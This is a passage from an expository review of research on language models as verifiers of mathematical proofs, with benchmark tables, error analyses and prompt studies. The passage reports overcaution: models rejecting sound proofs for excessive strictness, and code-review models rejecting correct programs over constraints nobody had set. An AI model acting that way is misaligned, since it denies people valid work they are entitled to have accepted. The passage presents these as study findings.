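Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected almost as many flawed solutions as GPT-5 but located 26 fewer errors, so comparing only their verdicts would make the two models look about equally good at finding mistakes.

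Some of these misplaced objections have merit. A verifier may miss the first error but catch a later one, or detect a contradiction that the first error caused. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since experts often disagree about which step contains the first error. But a verifier can also reject a flawed solution because of a step that is sound.

The same gap appears in newer models, even when a much weaker model wrote the proofs. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses the proof checker Lean to help locate errors. They tested it on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 Olympiad and 200 university problems, in which experts had marked the first error, if any. They also prompted six general-purpose models to do the same task without Lean. In the table, "verdict" is the percentage of proofs that a model correctly judged sound or flawed. "Exact" also requires the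 model to identify the first wrong step in a flawed proof. Both are ordinary accuracies, so they are not comparable with balanced F1.

| Model | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact | University, verdict | University, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
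| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

On the Olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict for 309 and the exact answer for 253. In the remaining 56, it correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step. The gap between verdict accuracy and exact-answer accuracy ranged from 7.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on university problems to 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Olympiad problems. Models also named the wrong step when checking work by GPT-4o, which was two years old and far weaker than most of them, so the strength of the model that wrote the proof can't be the only reason for these mistakes.

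### Right verdict, wrong reason

A verifier can name the right step without understanding the error, since it may object to something else in the same paragraph. VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, therefore also tests the verifier's explanation. Its 888 proofs cover undergraduate and doctoral mathematics.

Suppose a critic reads the proof from VerifierBench that the circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The fatal error is in step 9, which assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists. The critic accepts that step but rejects the proof because an earlier step leaves out a routine calculation. Its verdict is right, but if someone followed its advice and added the calculation, the proof would still be invalid. The critic gets full credit in the benchmark's "rough" score and half credit in the stricter one.

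The table gives results for ten of the eleven model settings. The first three columns are based only on the verdict, and the last two are also based on the reasons. GPT-5.5-xhigh is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict | Credit on flawed proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
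| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 50.3% | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 43.0% | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 50.8% | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |
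| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 30.7% | 46.4 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh's score fell from 76.0 to 64.9 when the grading took its reasons into account. Across all eleven settings, the score on flawed proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points. Scores on sound proofs barely changed, because those proofs have no error to explain.

The drop of 12.3 points understates how often the reasons were poor, because a rejection for mostly wrong reasons still earns half credit. GPT-5.5-xhigh received 55.1 points of credit for every 73.3 correct rejections, or about 0.75 each. Nearly all its critiques may have found the fatal error but missed a lesser one or added a minor false complaint, or half may have been fully right and half mostly wrong. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth, so 64.9 can't be read as the share of errors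 the model found.

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38% of flawed proofs, but earned about 0.92 points for each of these rejections, the highest average of any model. At most about 15% of its correct rejections could have been mostly for the wrong reasons, compared with at most about 50% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. This is probably because a strict critic gets more verdicts right by luck. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 21% of sound proofs, so it often made objections that the experts didn't share. If it made them equally often in flawed proofs where it had missed the real error, luck would account for about 7 percentage points of its 73% rejection rate on flawed proofs. For Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected under 4% of sound proofs, luck would account for about 2 percentage points of its 38%.

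gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, assigned the stricter score. It counted a complaint as matching an expert's note only if the complaint pointed to the same step, gave essentially the same reason and was supported by the text of the proof. It also graded its own critiques, though its low score suggests that it didn't favor them much. An error rate of about 3% is too small to explain an 18-point drop on flawed proofs, but it makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh meaningless.

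DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first here, but on Wang, Wu and colleagues' Olympiad proofs it ranked behind Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. The two benchmarks used different prompts and mathematics, so neither result shows how well it checks proofs in general.

VerifierBench is deliberately difficult, so models would probably be more accurate on an ordinary batch of proofs. All the critics in the table worked from a prompt alone, but Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, which beat GPT-5.5-xhigh on proofs held back from its training. The VerifierBench results, the *FaithSieve* results and the newer Hard2Verify scores date from July and August 2026, so they don't cover models released since September.

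### Grading whole proofs

Several other benchmarks compare a model's mark for an entire proof with an expert's mark. They don't test whether the model can locate the error, because two graders can give the same proof 3 out of 7 while objecting to different parts of it. But marks can distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one, which a verdict of "flawed" can't do.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, introduced ProofBench (unrelated to the Lean benchmark of the same name), a set of 435 solutions by o3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 to 145 competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, has o3 grade each solution several times, given a reference solution and the marking scheme, and combines the results. Its marks differed from the experts'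 by an average of 0.926 points.

ProofGrader was accurate enough to help choose between proofs. When it picked one of 16 candidate proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices had an average expert mark of 4.14. A simple pass-or-fail grader's choices averaged 2.48, and always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple grader and the best possible choices. In one case, experts gave a proof 6 out of 7, and a grader using the full scale gave it the same mark, but a grader limited to pass or fail gave it zero.

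The marking scheme and reference solution help graders a lot, but they don't exist for new mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested graders with and without these aids on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and larger disagreements lower the score more. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.76. Models with both aids stayed below 0.70, and the best model without them reached only 0.53.

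Some of the models also graded too generously, even with both aids. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many out of 7 and Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh. The sample is small, and the researchers made the flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct ones. Natural errors may be harder to catch, so the models might grade proofs written by other models even more generously.

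*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on natural errors, using more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. A proof passed if its mark was at least 0.9 out of 1. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven models tested as graders, DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, at 72.2%, partly because its mistakes canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. A grader can therefore estimate the share of sound proofs well but still be unreliable on individual proofs.

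GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed, compared with 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate of 74.1% implies that it failed about 9% of the proofs that experts had passed, which would give it a balanced F1 of about 74. This is close to the best verdict scores on VerifierBench, but these graders also had marking criteria that experts had refined for each problem.

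Ospanov and colleagues describe IMO-GradingBench as a benchmark for automatic grading with reference solutions and guidelines. Gonzalez and colleagues cite several human evaluations of Olympiad proofs, including the Open Proof Corpus (2025), a large study of model-written proofs. In these evaluations, language models often overestimated the proofs' quality.

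## Why do verifiers miss errors and flag sound steps?

Weaker critics mostly fail by accepting flawed work. Some of the strongest catch far more errors but also reject many sound proofs, usually for lacking detail.

### Accepting flawed steps

The critics in Hard2Verify differed much more in how many flawed steps they caught than in how many sound steps they accepted. When they labelled every step, GPT-5 accepted 94% of sound steps and flagged 79% of flawed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98% and flagged 44%, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 98% and flagged only 10%. The lowest-ranked critics came close to marking every step correct.

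Pandit and colleagues looked at what one mid-ranking open model, Seed-OSS-36B, wrote about steps it had wrongly accepted. In a problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equation between polynomials holds at one input, and had concluded that the coefficients on the two sides must match. This doesn't follow, since x² and 2x − 1, for example, are different polynomials but both equal 1 when x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalization from one input to all inputs. On a 2024 shortlist problem, it accepted a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out one of the cases.

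In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judge Olympiad proofs that experts had graded. They then read critiques of flawed proofs that the models had passed and found two recurring behaviors behind these mistakes.

A critic with the first habit repeats the flawed reasoning and so approves it. The open model gpt-oss-120b did this with a proof that combined inequalities invalidly. With the cosine chain above, such a critic might paraphrase step 2 without testing it, writing that cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos 208° equals cos(−28°).

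The second habit is filling in a missing argument instead of reporting the gap. gpt-oss-120b did this with a proof that didn't cover every case. In the VerifierBench proof about the circle, a critic might fill in the fact that a shortest curve exists and pass step 9, although the proof never shows this. Naik and colleagues report both habits in all the models they studied but don't count how often each occurs.

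Kong and colleagues classified the flaws in invalid proofs from VerifierBench that two models had accepted. The counts suggest that gaps in the proofs make up a large share of the errors that verifiers miss.

| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Wrong calculation | 15 | 32 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
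| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Other | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Leaps and incomplete arguments make up 58% of the flaws each model missed. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed fewer flaws of every kind, but in much the same proportions. Such gaps may have been more common in the proofs, so these counts don't show that gaps are harder to catch than wrong calculations.

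Training may encourage models to accept too much. *When Verification Fails* (2026), a study of how models check scientific claims, points out that most training tasks reward a model for finding some evidence that supports an answer. A verifier instead has to make sure that no requirement fails. The study describes models that check the most prominent requirement and overlook the others. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, to check its own answers more strictly, it also gave better reasons for its rejections.

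A model's verdicts also depend on how it checks. In *SVSR* (2026), which covers problems that combine text and images, models that checked an answer by solving the problem again strongly tended to confirm it. Models that assumed the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but were less accurate overall. *SVSR* suggests that the original reasoning may influence a model when it solves the problem again.

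A critic can also miss an error that it has the mathematical ability to find. Naik and colleagues used software to search for better instructions for gpt-oss-120b, testing them on 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, and for 137 of the proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the right error. Because the search tuned the prompts on those same proofs, the result shows that the model could find these errors with help, but doesn't measure how well it would do on new proofs.

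### Rejecting sound proofs

GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs on VerifierBench, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's rejections to excessive strictness. The model often rejected proofs for conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation choices. In one example, a verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because the argument uses a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

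Five of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's rejections came from misunderstanding a convention. For example, mathematicians can build the Borel sets, a standard collection of sets of real numbers, from either open or closed intervals. A verifier that accepts only open intervals may reject a valid proof that uses closed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh made no mistakes of this type, and almost all of its false rejections concerned how much detail a proof must include.

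This is partly a disagreement about standards. The benchmark's prompt instructs critics to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it, and to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. The experts worked under similar rules. Because even a recoverable error makes a proof count as incorrect, a critic loses credit if it accepts a small omission that the experts marked as an error or rejects one that they considered routine. The instructions don't define exactly when an omission becomes an error, so some of the 94 rejections are probably based on a reasonable reading of them.

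The same doubt applies to some of the false acceptances. GPT-5.5-xhigh passed 11 proofs that refer to the wrong earlier step. These proofs may contain no mathematical mistake, because Kong and colleagues use the wrong-reference category when the underlying statement is correct.

But a higher standard of rigor can't fully explain GPT-5.5-xhigh's results. A critic that simply demanded more justification than the experts should have caught nearly all the leaps they marked as errors. GPT-5.5-xhigh passed 51 proofs with such leaps and rejected 94 valid proofs over details the experts considered harmless.

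Naik and colleagues found that a model's measured accuracy can depend on the grading standard and the prompt. They normally counted a proof as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7. When they also accepted proofs that scored 6, balanced accuracy changed for most models, even though the critiques were the same. A prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation made models reject many more sound proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The researchers suggest that a critic working step by step may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent inconsistency.

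Some verifiers err on the side of leniency. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its own verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was right about 13 of them. In ten of those 13, the paper's verifier accepted a solution that left out an important step, though the solution's approach could usually have plausibly led to a full proof. In two others, it rejected a valid argument that reused the same pattern of reasoning without spelling out the analogy.

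Models also confuse "not shown" with "wrong" outside mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzes 934 cases in which models overseeing other work rejected something correct. Many of these rejections included the objection that it was unclear which option a piece of evidence described. Labelling the evidence eliminated this objection. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as failed because nothing in the evidence confirmed it.

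Models reviewing code sometimes invent requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs with confident explanations based on constraints nobody had set or on speculation about how the programs might fail. The researchers caution that their prompts may have changed the standard the models applied, so some of these rejections may not reflect bad reasoning.

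### Where an error starts and where it shows

A critic may notice that something is wrong but name a step after the real mistake. In one ProcessBench problem, Christina has 12 good days in a 30-day month. Eight of the first 24 days are good, and the next three are good, neutral and good. The question is how many good days are left, and the answer is 12 − 8 − 2 = 2.

In a test by Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), reported in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, GPT-4 was checking a solution and named a later error instead of the first one. Step 2 of the solution says that 30 − 24 = 6 days remain. The subtraction is right, but the problem also describes three of those six days, and human annotators marked this step as the first error. GPT-4 named step 5, which adds three good days when only two of the three are good. Step 5 is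 indeed wrong, and its mistake is easier to see than the one in step 2.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this is a general weakness of checking steps in order. A verifier that looks only at the problem and the earlier steps may accept a plausible mistake, then reject a later step where its consequences become obvious. Their method, PRO, has a general-purpose model look in both directions:

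1. The model checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step is a sound basis for the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that part of the chain into smaller pieces and checks it again.
3. Once it finds an inconsistency, the model lists up to five steps that might have caused it. It rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite repairs the reasoning, and chooses the most likely source.

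In one medical example, a chain explains why a 10-year-old boy has type 1 diabetes. Step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 describe genetic and immune factors and look reasonable. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV, an existing method that checks only forward, placed the error at step 5, while PRO correctly identified step 2. The example is imperfect because confusing insulin with furosemide doesn't obviously follow from the claim in step 2 and could be a separate mistake.

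The table compares GoV with PRO on the grade-school part of ProcessBench and on 450 medical chains, half of which contained an inserted error. Each cell gives GoV's result first, then PRO's.

| Model | Grade school, errors located | Grade school, sound chains accepted | Medical, errors located | Medical, sound chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% → 68.1% | 94.8% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
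| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% → 76.8% | 97.4% → 90.7% | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% → 80.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 92.8% | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

PRO made little difference on the grade-school problems. Its largest gain there was with Qwen2.5-72B, which located 12 more errors but also rejected 13 more sound chains. On the medical chains, all four models located more errors with PRO, but three of them also rejected more sound chains, by roughly the same number. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which located 33 more errors and rejected only four more sound chains.

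The best evidence that errors become harder to trace as they spread comes from an artificial arithmetic task whose length the researchers could control. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO, which looks back for the source of an error, scored 1 point below GoV on the shortest chains, then 4, 8 and 10 points above it as the chains grew longer. But both methods got much worse, falling from more than 98 on the shortest chains to 46.6 for GoV and 56.5 for PRO on the longest.

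These models are all well behind those of late 2026, which may trace errors better. The *FaithSieve* results above suggest that the problem remains, since GPT-5.4 rejected 56 flawed Olympiad proofs but named the wrong step. Those results don't show how often the step it named was a later consequence of the real error.

### Does a good solver make a good checker?

A model that can't follow the mathematics in a proof is unlikely to find a subtle mistake in it. Pandit and colleagues note that their ranking of critics roughly matches the models' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need a basic level of that ability. But a model that can write good proofs isn't necessarily good at checking proofs.

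Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The same models wrote their own proofs for these problems and checked 91 existing ones. Credit on flawed proofs depends on the critic's reasons as well as its verdict, as in the stricter VerifierBench score. The table gives six of the eleven entries.

| Model | Score for writing proofs | Sound proofs accepted | Credit on flawed proofs | Balanced F1 |
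|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across all eleven entries, the ranking for writing proofs had a correlation of 0.78 with credit on flawed proofs, −0.49 with accepting sound ones, and 0.21 with balanced F1. Better provers caught more errors but also tended to reject more valid proofs, which lowered their overall scores.

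Eleven entries are too few to measure these correlations precisely, and two of them are GPT-5.5 at different reasoning settings. A rough 95% interval for the correlation between proving and catching errors is about 0.35 to 0.94, so the link is probably real. The interval for the correlation between proving and balanced F1 is about −0.4 to 0.7, so that correlation could be negative, zero or strongly positive. It also depends heavily on the two weakest provers, who are the two weakest checkers as well. Without them, it becomes about −0.44, while the correlation with catching errors is still about 0.6.

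The dispute over strictness also affects this result. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover and earned the most credit on flawed proofs, but it accepted barely half of the sound ones. If some of those rejections were reasonable, the 0.21 figure understates how closely solving and checking are related.

Checking a solution may still be easier for a model than writing one. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions to Hard2Verify problems. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it later labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was higher on all but a few problems. They conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

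However, a critic can outscore the solver in this comparison without checking reliably. A critic that labels every step "correct" agrees with the human labels on exactly the sound steps, so its checking score equals the solver's score. To do better, a critic only has to catch a few errors without rejecting many sound steps. If half of a solution's steps are sound, a critic with Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates would label about 71% of the steps correctly, well above the solver's 50%, but would miss more than half of the flawed ones.

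Zhang, Fu and Jin tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 each checked solutions better on problems they could solve themselves. On MATH problems, GPT-5 gave the correct first-error answer 70.5% of the time when it had solved the problem and 24.6% when it hadn't. The gap was also large on grade-school problems and for GPT-4.

There are two reasons to doubt that solving the problem caused this difference. First, step numbering seems to have distorted the scores. GPT-5 located the first error in only 4.8% of flawed grade-school solutions, while the older GPT-4o has a balanced F1 of 79.2 on the same data. In one case, a solution for tan 315° claimed that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 identified this mistake and explained it correctly, but received no credit because it called the step 3 and the benchmark, which counts from 0, called it step 2.

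The second is that the two groups probably contained different mixes of solutions. Because the models got credit for so few flawed solutions, their accuracy on a group of problems depends mostly on how many of the solutions were sound. Problems that GPT-5 fails are probably also hard for the models that wrote the solutions, so more of those solutions will be flawed. This could produce the whole gap even if being able to solve a problem didn't help GPT-5 check solutions to it.

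Training experiments give more direct evidence that solving and checking are separate skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to produce solutions got little better at judging them, and in some cases worse. Models trained to check their own solutions also got better at checking other models' solutions.

Verifiers become especially unreliable when a problem is beyond their own knowledge, and can then both miss real flaws and reject sound arguments. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer while a second, the verifier, questions it and decides whether to accept it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more likely to be right than those it rejected.

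### Checking one's own work

A model that checks its own solution may make the same mistake twice. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the sound steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini also had trouble catching its own errors, but this may not be bias toward its own work, since GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch. GPT-5 had no similar trouble with its own errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all sound steps regardless of which model wrote them.

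*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations more carefully. Six models checked answers to questions about medical images, and the researchers examined only the wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after a statistical model adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's mistakes are.

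The effect was large, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For example, a verifier that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% to 79% of its own. The effect may differ in size for mathematical proofs, where the verifier can examine the reasoning step by step.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no clear disadvantage when a model reviewed text it had written. The experiment used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and Claude itself reviewed them, with Claude working in a new session that did not include the conversation in which it had written them. GPT-5.4's F1 did not differ significantly from Claude's, but the two models found partly different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that either one found, compared with 52% for separate sessions of Claude.

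This result doesn't contradict *Verification Mirage*, because the errors were planted. Claude wrote the surrounding text but didn't make those mistakes in its own reasoning, so there was less reason to expect it to repeat them when checking. The records of Claude's reviews are also less reliable than those for the other models because they omit its original output.

A model's bias toward its own work probably also depends on the task. Earlier studies found it most clearly when models scored or compared the quality of free-form writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or none in four models when they revised text to meet requirements that could be checked objectively. Proof checking resembles both tasks, because whether an equation is true can be checked objectively, but how much detail a proof needs is a matter of judgment.

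## Can better prompts and more computation make a general-purpose critic reliable?

A different prompt, longer reasoning or a better-organized solution to check can often improve a general-purpose critic without further training. But some of these changes mostly make the critic stricter or more lenient, so it catches more errors and rejects more correct work, or does less of both, without getting much better at telling correct work from errors.

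### One number or a label for every step

Pandit and colleagues used two methods to find the first error in Hard2Verify solutions. In one, they asked the critic for the number of the first wrong step. In the other, they had it label every step and took the first "no". Switching to labels raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Of the 23 prompted critics, 12 improved and 11 got worse.

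The researchers hypothesize that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely. This would help models that judge single steps well and could hurt those that don't. The counts below, calculated from the published scores, only partly support this hypothesis. Each cell gives the result for the first-error prompt, then for step labels.

| Model | Balanced F1 | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
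|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60.0 → 63.3 | 36 → 34 | 73 → 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 16.4 → 10.7 | 18 → 38 | 16 → 9 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini located more errors when they labelled every step, as the hypothesis predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro located two fewer errors, and its whole gain came from accepting 12 more sound solutions. Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also accepted more sound solutions but missed more errors. A request for the first error may imply that one exists, whereas labelling every step makes it easy to write "yes" each time.

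To test the hypothesis that close inspection matters, researchers would need prompts that differ in only one respect. They could have a model comment on every step and then return either a single number or a full list of labels. If the hypothesis is right, both versions should do about equally well and beat a prompt that asks for no comments. The test would also need to control for how long the model thinks, because longer thinking helps by itself.

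Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They had GPT-5.4 mini check each step of the Hard2Verify solutions in a separate call, with the whole solution as context. This should force closer inspection than asking for a list of labels, but the model caught fewer flawed steps than in one ordinary call, although its flags were more often right. To catch as many, the researchers had to repeat the procedure six times, about 56 calls per solution in total, and count a step as flawed if any run flagged it. So checking one step at a time isn't enough, at least for this model. Part of the reason may be that when the model finds a mistake in a single call, it can also mark the later steps that depend on it, while with separate calls it has to find the mistake again each time.

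### Longer thinking and repeated votes

Three of the models Pandit and colleagues tested have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Moving from low to high raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B, from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B, and by about 9 points for GPT-5. These scores are for labelling every step, so they don't show how much the high setting helps a model find the first error.

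The researchers then tested whether many brief judgments could produce the same improvement. They sampled 32 responses per solution from gpt-oss-20B at its low setting and simulated majority votes among 4 to 16 of them. Voting scored barely higher than a single response and well below the high setting. The researchers suggest that spending more time on each step helps more than several quick readings because checking is sequential, with each step building on the ones before.

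Another reason is that a majority vote removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. Suppose a critic detects a certain error in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of five runs will detect it only 16% of the time. If the proof is rejected whenever at least one run reports an error, five runs will detect the error 83% of the time. But if the critic wrongly rejects a sound proof in 5% of runs, the same rule will reject that proof 23% of the time.

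*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) shows this limit of voting. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that gpt-oss models had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgments did not fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison.

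The stricter rule, which rejects a step if any run flags it, catches more errors. Over eight runs with the ordinary Hard2Verify prompt, GPT-5.4 mini flagged around 90% of the flawed steps at least once, but each extra run also added false flags. Shao and colleagues used a similar rule with their trained critic, requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks.

Repeating a critic's evaluation is more useful for comparing solutions than for accepting or rejecting one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at computer tasks. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of using the single score it wrote. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. Mahdavi and colleagues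 similarly got better at picking the best proof from a set as they averaged more judgments, up to about 32 per proof. An average preserves small differences in confidence that a yes-or-no vote discards, and a comparison can still be correct when the critic is too lenient toward both candidates.

### The effect of a strict prompt

Naik and colleagues published the most detailed study of prompts for judging proofs in April 2026. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low and high reasoning settings, along with four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena, three collections of model-written Olympiad proofs that people had graded. The critics had no reference solutions or marking schemes. Each gave a verdict on the whole proof with three prompts:

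- IMOBench asks for a careful analysis and a verdict, with few other instructions.
- ProofBench7pt has the model grade the proof on a scale from 0 to 7.
- GIMO demands a strict evaluation of every step.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over the prompts and collections, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting. The researchers also ran each prompt three times and measured self-consistency, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time. The small models scored up to about 25 points lower than the large ones. Higher reasoning settings made every model more consistent. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a critic that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent. But an inconsistent critic makes some of its mistakes by chance.

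The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher than the large models' on average, while the false rejection rates of the two groups differed by only 1.1 points.

The GIMO prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it made the model reject many sound proofs, but it also brought false acceptances close to zero for most models. Mahdavi and colleagues had found that the same prompt helped Qwen3-30B, a small open reasoning model. With a general-purpose prompt, Qwen3-30B accepted nearly all the sound proofs in ProofArena, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. With GIMO, that share rose to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. A strict prompt can therefore improve a critic that accepts almost everything, but it can also make a critic that already catches most errors reject too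 many sound proofs.

A stricter prompt also did little to help Qwen3-30B tell good solutions from bad ones. Mahdavi and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions to 19 hard contest problems. With the general prompt, it accepted 75% of the right-answer solutions, and 58% of everything it accepted had the right answer. With the stricter GIMO prompt, it accepted 16% of the right-answer solutions, and the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only to 65%. Some of the right-answer solutions it rejected may have deserved rejection, because bad reasoning can still reach the right answer.

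### Twelve calls with different instructions

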